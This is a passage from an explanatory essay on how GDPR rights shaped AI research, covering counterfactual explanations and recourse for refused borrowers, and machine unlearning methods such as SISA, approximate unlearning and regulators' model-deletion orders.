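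Druce and colleagues tried to explain the moves of an agent that had learned to play Amidar, an old video game in which the player fills in a board while dodging enemies. The agent played well and seemed to make clever escapes, but the software they used to find what would have changed each move produced no sensible answers. They suspected a bug until they tested the agent itself. Its score collapsed when they removed enemies or filled in parts of the board beforehand. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations, so there was no general strategy to explain.

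They then tested explanations on people who had spent 50 to 100 hours playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Each participant could hand some of their troops to an AI helper, which the researchers had secretly sabotaged. One version failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. After seeing explanations, participants understood the helper's weaknesses better and scored higher, and some used their own troops to lure enemies out of that quarter. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations.

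The participants' beliefs about the AI were hard to change. Some called it "scared of the big enemies", and others rejected correct explanations because no human would fail that way. Druce and colleagues concluded that an explanation has to suit its user, the situation and the time available. This also applies to a bank writing to a refused borrower, but the programme was studying a different problem. A soldier needs to know when to rely on a machine and has time to train with it, whereas CK needed to know why a company had refused her and whether she could object.

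The GDPR still appears in the programme's literature review, which Mueller and colleagues wrote for DARPA. The review mentions a European "right to an explanation" among the reasons XAI matters, and cites Goodman and Flaxman. But it calls the GDPR "a proposed regulation" in February 2019, nine months after the regulation had begun to apply. The reviewers evidently knew that the law made their subject sound important, but they are unlikely to have been designing anything to comply with it.

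### What 16,000 papers show

The largest study of the field, *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), is by the same three CNIL researchers and covers more than 16,000 publications. Terms such as "explainable AI" suddenly became more common from 2016, which Berkouk and colleagues connect with DARPA's programme. The most-cited papers name the GDPR as a major motive from 2017 onwards. A regulator's staff might be expected to give the regulation a larger role, so their emphasis on DARPA is fairly persuasive.

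The order of events is weaker evidence than it looks, because a paper prompted by a law adopted in April 2016 might well not appear until 2017. A count of papers on "explainable AI" also exaggerates the growth in research, because the new terms gradually replaced the older term "interpretability".

In Jacovi's collection of 5,199 papers, which runs to the end of 2022, 44.4% of the citations from computer science XAI papers to papers classified as law go to a single article, *Accountable Algorithms*. Jacovi's percentages for the ten most-cited law papers are consistent with a total of only 54 such citations, 24 of them to that article. If that is the total, thousands of technical papers on explanation made almost no use of legal scholarship.

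Jacovi's database makes the neglect of legal scholarship look worse than it was, because it files Goodman and Flaxman's paper under mathematics and a legal article called *The Right to Explanation, Explained* under economics. Goodman and Flaxman's is the third most-cited XAI paper in mathematics. Many technical authors seem to have learned about the GDPR from this short paper, which was written for a machine-learning audience, and not to have read the lawyers who disagreed with it.

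Medicine produces more XAI papers than any discipline except computer science, according to Berkouk and colleagues. A doctor usually makes the final decision about a diagnosis or treatment, so Article 22 would often not apply. The GDPR can hardly have been the main reason for research on explaining brain scans to radiologists. The law is most relevant to lending and hiring, so a better test of its influence would be whether XAI research grew faster in those fields than in medicine or image recognition after 2016. Neither study reports this comparison.

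Companies also had commercial reasons to want explanations. The talk *Le champ de l'Explainable AI* (Berkouk, 2022) cited the GDPR alongside an IBM survey in which 90% of companies using neural networks considered it critical to be able to explain how an algorithm reached a decision. Some of those companies may have been thinking of regulators, but managers also want to understand a model's errors before customers discover them.

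### Does explainable AI protect the rest of AI from criticism?

Berkouk and colleagues suggest, more provocatively, that XAI has grown because it works as a "shield". When regulators, journalists and the public complain that AI is opaque, a separate group of researchers responds with a steady supply of explanation methods, and the people who build the most powerful models can carry on as before. They present this as a hypothesis and say that nobody planned it.

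Berkouk and colleagues offer three main pieces of evidence. Nearly 60% of the 100 most-cited XAI authors had published nothing on deep learning before they took up XAI. Of the 100 most-cited authors in AI as a whole, only ten appear in the XAI database, and only one helped write any of the 100 most-cited XAI papers. Literature surveys' share of XAI papers is at least five times their share of papers on comparable computer science topics. Berkouk and colleagues think these surveys mainly help outsiders, such as companies and regulators, navigate the available methods.

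In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some popular explanation methods can, in certain cases, do no better than random guessing at showing how a feature influences a model. Proofs that fairness criteria conflict changed the questions fairness researchers asked, but Berkouk and colleagues add that XAI researchers seemed strangely untroubled by negative results and mostly went on producing new methods.

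The evidence about authors is weaker than it appears. Deep learning had only recently become dominant in 2016, so plenty of good computer scientists had published nothing on it. Explaining a model to a doctor or a borrower also takes knowledge of medicine or psychology that people who build neural networks rarely have. Berkouk and colleagues don't compare XAI with other applied fields, such as robotics or medical imaging, where leading AI researchers may be just as scarce. If so, their absence from XAI would mean very little.

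The thesis would also be weaker if explanation research regularly changed how developers build their main models, or if the leading AI companies did a lot of it themselves. Some of them do study how their models work internally, but they call this mechanistic interpretability, so a count centred on XAI terms could miss part of it. Most importantly, if XAI is a shield, it should have stopped some regulatory demands, but Berkouk and colleagues do not show that any regulator dropped one because a company had produced an XAI explanation. Dun & Bradstreet unsuccessfully defended itself with trade secrecy.

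The surveys and the muted reaction to negative results are harder to dismiss. They suggest that researchers in the field respond to outside demand and have not agreed on what a good explanation is. That is a problem for anyone hoping to use their methods to comply with the law, even if the broader claim about a shield is wrong.

### What the law started, sped up and justified

The GDPR did not start explainable AI. Researchers had developed several of the field's most influential methods before the EU adopted the regulation, deep learning had made explanation an urgent problem, and DARPA would have funded its programme anyway. Without the GDPR, the field would very probably still be large and have much the same technical core.

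The GDPR did start the argument about a right to explanation, which drew some researchers' attention to the people affected by a decision. Earlier work had mostly served engineers, doctors and military operators, who have their own reasons to trust or distrust a model. A borrower who is refused a loan wants to know what went wrong and what to do about it. If the GDPR redirected research, it was most likely through this change in audience.

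The law probably also sped up the field's growth from 2017, because the threat of large fines gave companies a reason to pay for explanation tools and gave researchers a reason for their work that editors and funders would accept. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. In many technical papers, the GDPR seems only to have justified work that was already under way.

Most of this research probably did not serve the law's purpose, which is to let people understand and contest decisions about them. Decisions are often hard to explain for reasons other than the mathematics. Berkouk and colleagues cite a French report on public agencies that calculate benefits with simple written rules, the kind of program that should be easiest to explain. The agencies cannot explain the results because the code is decades old and programmers have patched it every time the law changed.

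## How did a legal argument about the GDPR produce counterfactual explanations?

Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the three scholars who had argued that the GDPR contains no right to explanation, soon worked with Russell on a way to give explanations. Their 2017 paper, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. This approach, called *counterfactual explanation*, is the clearest case of a technical method that researchers designed around a law.

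"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" starts from three things a refused applicant might want: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change before applying again. It concludes that the GDPR gives little help with any of them. On its reading, a company need not tell people which data mattered to a decision, so someone who wanted to contest it might have to check tens of thousands of records for a mistake. The regulation also does not directly address advice on future applications.

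Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals to fill these gaps in a way that companies could accept. A company can give a counterfactual without describing how its model works inside, so it doesn't have to explain a neural network to a layperson and is less likely to reveal trade secrets. They wanted companies to provide counterfactuals on request for every automated decision, favourable or not, even if a person had also taken part in it.

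### Finding the smallest change

Training adjusts a model to fit the data. To find a counterfactual, a programmer instead keeps the model fixed and adjusts the person's data until the answer changes. Let *x* be the person's real data, *x*′ an altered version, *f* the model and *y*′ the desired output. The program looks for the *x*′ that makes

λ × [*f*(*x*′) − *y*′]² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

as small as possible. The squared term is large when the altered data still give the wrong output. The distance *d* is large when the altered data differ a lot from the real data. The weight λ sets how much missing the desired output matters compared with changing the data. The program starts with a low λ and raises it until the output is close enough to *y*′.

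For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggested

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ,

where the sum runs over the features *k*, such as income and debt. MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To calculate it, one measures how far each person in the data is from the median and takes the median of those distances. Dividing by it makes features with different units comparable, so that a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up absolute changes also tends to give answers that alter only one or two features, which makes them easy to put in a sentence.

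Suppose a lender's score starts at 30, adds one point for every €1,000 of annual income and subtracts two for every €1,000 of debt. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and debts of €10,000 scores 40. Among the lender's customers, the MAD is €8,000 for income and €2,000 for debt. Each of these changes would bring the applicant to exactly 50:

| Change | Distance with MAD | Distance in thousands of euros, without MAD |
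|---|---|---|
| Income up by €10,000 | 10/8 = 1.25 | 10 |
| Debt down by €5,000 | 5/2 = 2.5 | 5 |
| Income up by €5,000 and debt down by €2,500 | 5/8 + 2.5/2 = 1.875 | 7.5 |

With the suggested distance, the smallest change is the rise in income. The program approaches it in steps. If income rises by *a* thousand euros, the quantity to minimise is λ(*a* − 10)² + *a*/8, which is smallest at *a* = 10 − 1/(16λ). When λ is 0.01, the program stops at a rise of €3,750 and a score of 43.75, because such a small λ gives too little weight to reaching a score of 50. When λ is 1, it stops at a rise of about €9,940 and a score of 49.94. The lender can round the rise up to €10,000 and tell the applicant that an income of €40,000 would have been enough.

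Without the MAD, the smallest change is to pay off €5,000 of debt. If the program squares the MAD-scaled changes before adding them, the smallest change is to raise income by €8,000 and cut debt by €1,000. All three statements are true of the same applicant and model, so whoever chooses the distance measure determines which advice the applicant gets.

Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with a small neural network they had trained to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test scores. They looked for the smallest change to each student's data that would give an average prediction. Measuring the change by unscaled squared distance produced impossible earlier grades, such as 8.4 and −1.6 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4. The distance they suggested left earlier grades unchanged and altered the test scores instead. For the two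 Black students among their five examples, it also changed their race to white, which exposed the model's dependence on race. They warned that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

Little of the mathematics was new. In 2013 David Martens and Foster Provost had published a method for finding which words to remove from a web page so that a program would stop classifying it as adult content. Other researchers were calculating the smallest change to a photograph that would make a neural network mislabel it. Wachter and colleagues describe the changed photograph as a counterfactual under another name. Two lawyers, Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, had suggested something similar in 2014, when they proposed letting consumers enter hypothetical changes to their credit histories and see the effect on their scores.

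Given these precursors, someone would probably have applied the method to loans even without the GDPR. The regulation supplied the setting, in which an applicant has a right to contest a decision and the company does not want to reveal its model. It also helped the idea spread. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) describes the claim that counterfactuals comply with the GDPR as the final boost to a research programme already supported by technical and psychological arguments.

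### From one counterfactual to a hundred methods

By early 2021, Keane and colleagues could find 100 distinct methods for generating counterfactuals. Many tried to correct a weakness in the original calculation.

The closest counterfactual may describe a case that could not exist. For example, a counterfactual for a two-room house might be that its price would have been higher with 2.312 rooms. Researchers therefore developed methods that keep the altered data close to real examples. A single counterfactual may also be useless to the person who gets it. If it calls for a higher income, an applicant who cannot earn more may still be able to pay off debt. Wachter and colleagues had already recommended giving several different options, and later methods search directly for a diverse set.

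A harder problem is that changing one thing in life usually changes others. In 2021 Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues pointed out that a counterfactual describes different data, but not the actions that would produce it. Suppose the applicant above would use half of any extra income to pay off debt within a year. A pay rise of €5,000 would then also reduce the debt by €2,500, which is enough for approval, so the applicant would need only half the €10,000 rise that the counterfactual recommends. If the applicant instead had to borrow €5,000 to move to a city with better-paid jobs, earning €10,000 more would leave the score at 40.

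Karimi and colleagues proposed searching for the *action* that requires the least effort, using a model of how each feature affects the others. This works only if someone knows those effects. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left causes out because they thought it extremely hard for a company to build an accurate causal model and explain it to a layperson. They also argued that someone checking their file for errors does not need a causal model. A wrong income figure is a mistake in one record, and correcting it does not change the person's debts.

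### The American duty to give reasons

In 1976, long before the GDPR, the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give rejected applicants the specific reasons, either with the refusal or on request. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so for credit decisions it is broader than the GDPR's right.

Under the regulation that implements the Act, a lender must state the principal reasons for its decision and may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary on the regulation advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. One method the commentary accepts for choosing them is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed.

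But the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The applicant in the example might learn only that their income was too low and their debts too high. This meets the lender's duty, but it does not tell the applicant whether they were €500 or €50,000 short.

In 2019 Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu drew on this duty when they studied *recourse*, a person's ability to get a different decision from a model by changing things they can control. Their method works on linear models like the lender's score above. The lender first marks which features a person can change, in which direction and by how much. The method then either finds the easiest set of changes that leads to approval or proves that there is none. For example, a pensioner with a fixed income of €18,000 and debts of €1,000 would score 46, and clearing the debts would raise the score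 only to 48, so this person has no recourse. A lender could run the method on all its refused applicants to count how many have no recourse.

The legal duty was over 40 years old by then, so, as with the EU's 1995 directive, it probably did not produce the research alone. For most of that time, lenders commonly used points tables, and a clerk could read the reasons off the table. Computer scientists probably became interested in the duty only when lenders began to consider models that nobody could read this way.

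Neither law requires recourse. The notice required by the American law explains a past decision, and of Wachter and colleagues' three aims, advice about the future is the only one they could not find in the GDPR. Yet Huang and Grote observe in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) that recourse has a more established literature than contestability, with formal definitions and technical tools, even though the GDPR explicitly protects the right to contest.

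Seeking recourse and contesting a decision require different counterfactuals. A recourse method leaves out race, sex and age because applicants can't change them, but a person who suspects age discrimination needs to know whether the decision would have been different if they had been younger. Software built for recourse may therefore help many borrowers while omitting the evidence that someone contesting a decision would most want. Recourse also assumes that the decision was right and that the applicant should change.

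### Tests on people

Few researchers tested their claim that counterfactuals are easy to understand. Keane and colleagues examined 117 papers and found that only 36 reported a user study. Of the 100 papers that proposed a method, only 25 tested that method on users, and seven compared it with another method. The existing user studies mostly found counterfactuals better than no explanation. Most methods try to change as few features as possible, but in studies at the University of Ulm, people preferred explanations that changed two or three features to those that changed only one.

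Later tests have had mixed results. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a model. Participants received either no explanation, the importance of each feature, an ordinary counterfactual with exact values, or a counterfactual with ranges of values. Only those who saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than those with no explanation. Those who saw ordinary counterfactuals also did better, but the difference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.079).

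Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of explanation, so their claim that the ranges are clearly superior goes too far. None of the explanations significantly helped people predict the model's output for a new house. If that holds for loans, a borrower could read a counterfactual and still not know how the lender would treat a different application.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, participants reported understanding counterfactuals less well than explanations based on the importance of each feature. This is some evidence against the argument that counterfactuals suit laypeople best.

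Other studies tested the measures that researchers use in place of human judgments. In a pilot with 20 online workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people preferred the closest counterfactual in only 64% of cases. The researchers then studied 41 people in realistic credit scenarios over two days and built a model that predicted their preferred option 84% of the time.

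*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease with seven standard measures, including distance and the number of changed features. The correlations were generally weak and varied between topics, and combining the measures did not reliably help. With 25 to 30 explanations per topic, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships. But a measure can replace people's judgments only if it is strongly related to them, so the results still cast doubt on methods tested only by computer.

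In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), about 200 people rated 30 scenarios. Their satisfaction depended most on whether the suggested change seemed feasible and whether they trusted it, and perceived fairness made little difference. A company could therefore satisfy people with a realistic suggestion even while its model treated them unfairly, so satisfaction does not show that people are protected. These studies also used exercises and scenarios, so they cannot show whether counterfactuals help people who were actually refused a loan to contest the decision or get a later application approved.

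### When the explainer is the opponent

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that better methods would not solve the main problem, which is a conflict of interest. A developer looking for errors in a model wants the most informative explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan produces the explanation itself and wants one that the applicant cannot use against it.

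The bank can choose among many true explanations, so it does not have to lie. Bordt and colleagues used a common type of model on the German credit data, which describe each person by 20 features, and found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every individual. If an applicant would have got the loan either by being a German citizen or by being richer, the bank can send only the explanation about wealth.

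The bank can also influence the explanations through its choice of model. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the credit data and compared their counterfactuals for a typical person about whom both reached the same decision. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. On medical data, one model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature and another had none, although the two were about equally accurate. An outside examiner would struggle to call either choice of model improper.

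Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner must be able to run test cases on the model to check an explanation. An examiner who can do that does not need the company's explanation, and can test directly whether the model treats groups differently. They conclude that, where society is unwilling to leave companies this much discretion, the only solution is to forbid such models and use ones that people can read or that are constrained in some other way.

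One response to Bordt and colleagues' challenge is to make cheating detectable. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. The bank first commits to one model by publishing a code that it cannot later match to a different one. With each decision, it sends a proof that it calculated the explanation correctly from that model. In tests on neural networks with the standard version of LIME, the explanation method from 2016, producing a proof took at most a minute and a half, and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

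This prevents a bank from using one model for decisions and a less objectionable one for explanations. Yadav and colleagues tested it on LIME, not on counterfactuals. It would not solve the main difficulty with counterfactuals, because a bank could prove that its counterfactual about income is true without mentioning the one about citizenship.

Huang and Grote offer a partial defence against that difficulty. They accept that a company can choose convenient counterfactuals, but argue that a person it rejects should be able to rely on any true one, even if it doesn't involve the smallest change. Suppose a rejected job applicant would have been hired with one more year of experience, and would also have been hired if he were white. Even if a program ranks the extra year as the smaller change, the counterfactual about race should be enough to trigger a review.

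To find such facts, people need to ask their own questions. Huang and Grote propose letting each person test a limited number of altered versions of their own data. The limit would constrain people because they have to test combinations of changes as well as single ones. A model might reject someone when only their race is changed to white or only their gender is changed to male, but accept them when both are changed. With five features that a company should not use, and one alternative value for each, there are 31 altered versions to test, and with ten features there are 1,023.

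Some complaints also depend on facts that are not in the model. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. A counterfactual could show that better test results would have got him an interview. He would still have needed to show that his illness caused the low scores and had little effect on his ability to do the work.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Wachter and colleagues had suggested in 2017 that individuals or independent auditors should be able to request counterfactuals through an automated service, and Bordt and colleagues want examiners to query the model directly. Bordt and colleagues' objection remains convincing when a company sends one counterfactual of its own choosing, which is the cheapest way to use the method, but it is much weaker when the person or an auditor chooses the queries.

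### Paragraph 62

In paragraph 62 of its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the Court of Justice wrote that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result.

In saying this, the judges did not approve Wachter and colleagues' method. They wrote that the Vienna court "could" reach this finding, which leaves the decision to that court, and they presented it as one possibility among others. They did not mention the smallest change, so a table showing how the score varies with each factor might work just as well. In the preceding paragraph of the judgment, they also wrote that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. A counterfactual about income alone would leave out age and address if the model also used them, so a company that sends only that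 sentence may still break the law.

The judgment cites no academic work, so it doesn't show whether the research influenced the Court. It relies on earlier cases, the opinion of the Advocate General (an independent adviser to the Court) and regulators' guidelines from 2018, and paragraph 62 cites nothing. Influence is plausible, because the paper appeared more than seven years before the ruling, was about the same regulation and was well known among lawyers and computer scientists. A Swiss legal commentary, CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, links the ruling to the research. It calls information about variations in the data a good method and refers readers to Wachter and colleagues.

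The judges could also have reached the idea without the research. Courts routinely ask whether an outcome would have been different if some fact had been different. The regulators' guidelines recommended real, tangible examples and, as Wachter and colleagues noted, suggested giving people tips on how to lower their insurance premiums. The similarity and the dates show that the research could have influenced the Court, perhaps through the parties' lawyers or the Advocate General, but confirming that it did would take a citation or a statement from someone involved.

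The ruling's effect on later research should be easier to study. In February 2025 the Court ruled that this kind of explanation may be enough, which gave companies that score people in Europe a new reason to pay for counterfactual methods.

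## What did the right to have data erased lead researchers to build?

Under the GDPR's *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, people can require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay if one of several grounds applies. For example, the organisation may no longer need the data, or may have processed them unlawfully. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* sets out the grounds. The right has exceptions, including one for some research.

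Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on the records of 10,000 patients, and one of them later asks the hospital to erase hers. The hospital can easily delete the record from its database, but this leaves the model unchanged. Training adjusted the model's parameters slightly in response to each patient's record, and no parameter holds her data alone. Article 17 does not mention models, so it leaves open whether the hospital must also remove her record's influence from the model.

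One reason to think the right to erasure must cover trained models is that they can reproduce their training data. Researchers recovered accurate addresses and phone numbers from GPT-2, an early language model. The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) concludes that the right does cover models, although retraining one for every request would be highly impractical. Many machine-learning papers assume this reading. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that it is still debated, and that requiring a whole model to be erased at one person's request would be an extreme interpretation of Article 17.

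Machine unlearning falls between these extremes. It is a family of methods for removing the effect of chosen training data from a trained model without full retraining.

### Unlearning before the GDPR

Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in their 2015 paper *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, a year before the EU adopted the GDPR. They already had European law in mind. In 2014 the EU's highest court had ruled that people could ask Google to remove certain links from searches for their names, and Cao and Yang noted that Google had removed 171,183 links by that October.

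But privacy was only one of their three reasons for unlearning. Another was security, because attackers can plant false data to mislead a program that detects malware. The third was convenience. After a friend borrowed a lab member's laptop and searched for the television show *Jeopardy!*, the lab member kept getting news about the show, even after deleting the search. Three of the four programs they tested their method on detect malware or spam, so security mattered at least as much as privacy in the experiments.

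One unlearning method makes a model depend on its training data only through a small number of sums. For example, a simple spam filter might record that 300 of 1,000 spam messages contain the word "prize". To forget one of those 300 messages, the program subtracts one from each count, leaving 299 of 999, without rereading the other messages. Retraining one malware detector took over a day, while unlearning with this method took less than a second.

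This does not work for neural networks. Each step of their training depends on the results of earlier steps, so there is no fixed set of sums to correct. Most later research tries to solve this harder problem.

Most research on machine unlearning came after the GDPR, and some of it cites the law as a motive. *Graph Unlearning* (2021), which extends unlearning to data about networks, introduces the subject with the words "Thanks to new legislation".

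### A definition strict enough for the law

*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019), an influential paper, opens with an event that had little to do with legislation. James Zou and three colleagues were working on machine learning at Stanford when one of them received an email from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers. Some participants had withdrawn, as the project allows at any time, and researchers could no longer use their data. But scientists had already trained thousands of models on the collection. The paper quotes the email before it turns to the GDPR.

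They defined deletion by comparison with a model that never had the data. Let *A* be a training procedure, *D* the data and *D*₋ᵢ the data without person *i*. A deletion procedure *R* is exact if

*R*(*D*, *A*(*D*), *i*) has the same probability distribution as *A*(*D*₋ᵢ).

The definition compares probabilities because training involves chance. Two runs on the same data usually give different models, so there is no single retrained model that the corrected model should match.

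Ginart and colleagues developed two algorithms that delete data from *k*-means models without fully retraining them each time. *k*-means sorts data into groups and represents each group by its average. One of the algorithms rounds these averages to a grid. If a group of 10,000 patients has an average age of 52.3, removing one patient hardly changes the average, and it still rounds to 52. The algorithm retrains only if the deletion would have changed a rounded value. Across six data sets, the two algorithms handled deletions more than 100 times faster on average than repeated retraining.

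Exact deletion does not guarantee privacy. Ginart and colleagues remark that a program could publish its entire data set and still satisfy the definition, as long as it published the correct remaining records after each deletion.

The law's influence is clearer in *Machine Unlearning* (2019), in which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues adopted a similar definition for neural networks. They wanted a guarantee that would satisfy the right to be forgotten, so they required a deleted record to have no influence at all on the model. They set aside the security problem that had interested Cao and Yang because its requirement is much weaker. A company that discovers planted data only needs to repair the damage to its model's accuracy. *Survey* (2021), a review of how models leak private data, also connects the GDPR with researchers' attention to defining and verifying forgetting.

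### Retraining only one shard

Bourtoule and colleagues called their method SISA training, for "sharded, isolated, sliced, and aggregated". The developer divides the training data into separate parts, or shards, and trains a model on each without sharing anything between them. The developer then classifies new cases by combining the models' votes. When someone asks for a record to be erased, the developer deletes it and retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The result meets the exact definition because the other models were never trained on that record.

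With 1,000,000 records in 20 equal shards, one deletion means retraining on about 50,000 records instead of almost a million. The saving shrinks quickly when a company collects requests and handles them together, because random requests fall in different shards. With *N* records, *S* shards and *K* requests, the expected number of records to retrain on is

*N* × [1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*] − *K*.

| Requests in one batch | Shards affected, on average | Records to retrain on |
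|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 226,000 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 641,000 |
| 60 | 19.1 | 954,000 |

At 60 requests, the developer might as well retrain everything. In experiments by Bourtoule and colleagues, the speed-up likewise disappeared once requests exceeded about three times the number of shards. Handling requests one by one keeps each retraining short, but 20 such retrainings still process about a million records in total, as many as a single full retraining for the whole batch.

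Slicing can reduce the retraining a little further. The developer feeds each shard to its model in portions and saves a copy of the model before adding each portion. To delete a record, the developer retrains from the last copy made before the model received that record. For a single request, this saves at most a third of the remaining work on average, and the copies take up storage.

SISA's main drawback is lower accuracy, since each model learns from less data. On records of shopping purchases, it handled eight requests 4.6 times faster than full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder test with photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster, and the share of photographs for which the right answer was among its top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced such losses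 by starting from a model already trained on public data and using SISA only for the later training, but this doesn't solve the problem for people whose data went into the first model.

"Machine Unlearning" argued that real requests would be rare enough for SISA to help, because figures from Google suggested about one request per million records. At that rate, a company with 100 million records would still receive 100 requests, and handling them together would affect nearly all of 20 shards. Such a company could use more shards, though, and still have enough examples to train each model.

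A company can also save work by putting people who are likely to request erasure in the same shard. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, cite evidence that wealthier and better-educated people are more likely to want their data removed, so deletion could gradually make a data set less representative. They tested full retraining, SISA and an approximate method on data about income, bank customers and criminal defendants. Fairness hardly changed when deletions were spread evenly, but SISA gave the fairest results when they were uneven. Their measures of fairness included a ratio of selection rates, taken from employment law, that programmers call disparate impact.

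### Approximate unlearning and how to test it

Approximate methods change the existing model's parameters and allow a small difference from a retrained model. One such method, AmnesiacML, keeps a record of how each batch of training data changed the parameters. To remove the influence of a person's data, it subtracts the changes made by the batches that contained it. This is fast, but some of the influence remains because those batches also affected every later step of training.

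Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, give the usual formal guarantee. For every set *B* of possible models, it requires

Pr(unlearned model is in *B*) ≤ *e*^ε × Pr(retrained model is in *B*) + δ,

and the same with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact.

For example, let *B* be all the models that would refuse a particular applicant a loan, and suppose retraining without the deleted data produces such a model 20% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the unlearning method must produce one between 18.1% and 22.1% of the time. An observer who sees the result then learns very little about whether the company retrained or used the unlearning method.

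The formula comes from *differential privacy*, a standard that limits how much any one person's record can affect a result. Bourtoule and colleagues had rejected differential privacy as a substitute for unlearning because the limit is never zero. A model that no record could affect would learn nothing.

Proofs of the approximate guarantee mostly cover simple models. For a large neural network, checking the guarantee directly would mean retraining many times, which the method is supposed to avoid. Researchers therefore test indirectly, by checking that the model still performs well on the remaining data and by trying *membership inference*, an attack that uses a model's outputs to guess whether a given record was in the training data. If the attack labels deleted records as training data no more often than records the model never trained on, the deletion looks successful.

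A model can fail this test by forgetting too much. If it makes unusually bad predictions about one former patient, an attacker can infer that the hospital deleted her record. Deleting some records can also make others easier to detect. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) describes another problem, which arises when deletion requests depend on what people have already seen of the model. If one patient asks for deletion because of another's data, the pattern of requests can carry information about the deleted record into later models. The paper finds existing methods inadequate and argues that protecting people whose records are deleted also requires protecting the privacy of those whose records remain.

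An inspector cannot tell from a model's parameters whether a person's data has been erased, because training on the same data can produce different parameters and training on different data can produce identical ones. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore rely on the training procedure as evidence, so the person who asked for erasure has to trust that the company followed it.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

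Two of SISA's inventors, Christopher Choquette-Choo and Nicolas Papernot, later joined Cooper and more than 30 other researchers and lawyers in warning against expecting too much of unlearning. The group distinguishes *removal*, which eliminates the influence of training data on a model, from *suppression*, which makes certain outputs less likely. Researchers now call both unlearning, but achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

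Even if a company removes every record that contains someone's phone number and retrains from scratch, the model might still generate the number from patterns in other numbers. It might also infer the person's health from their age and address, if a user supplies them, because it has learned about similar people. CommonCanvas, an image generator, is an example of this happening in practice. Its developers trained it only on images with permissive licences, but it can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, partly because the images include people's own holiday photographs.

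Suppression has the opposite weakness. A filter can stop a chatbot from mentioning a person, but the person's data may still influence the model. The filter may also need to store the information the person asked the company to erase.

Whether the law requires removal or suppression depends on why someone wants erasure. If they object to a company using their data without consent, removal is the natural remedy, and suppression doesn't address their objection. If they are worried about what strangers can find out, suppression may matter more. The EU court chose suppression in a 2019 case about Google. It held that the company had to keep certain links out of results on the European versions of its search engine, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying information.

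For the largest models, removal is usually impractical. Developers have to plan for SISA before training begins, so they cannot apply it to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3. SISA is also very expensive at that scale. Cooper and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance, and suggest that regulators ask whether a company made reasonable efforts.

### What regulators have ordered

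American regulators have ordered companies to delete entire models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first did so in 2019, when it told Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from data the company had collected without proper notice or consent, as Gesser, Rubin and Gressel recount. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo app. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), Everalbum had 90 days to delete any model it had developed "in whole or in part" using illegally collected data, and later reported that it had done so.

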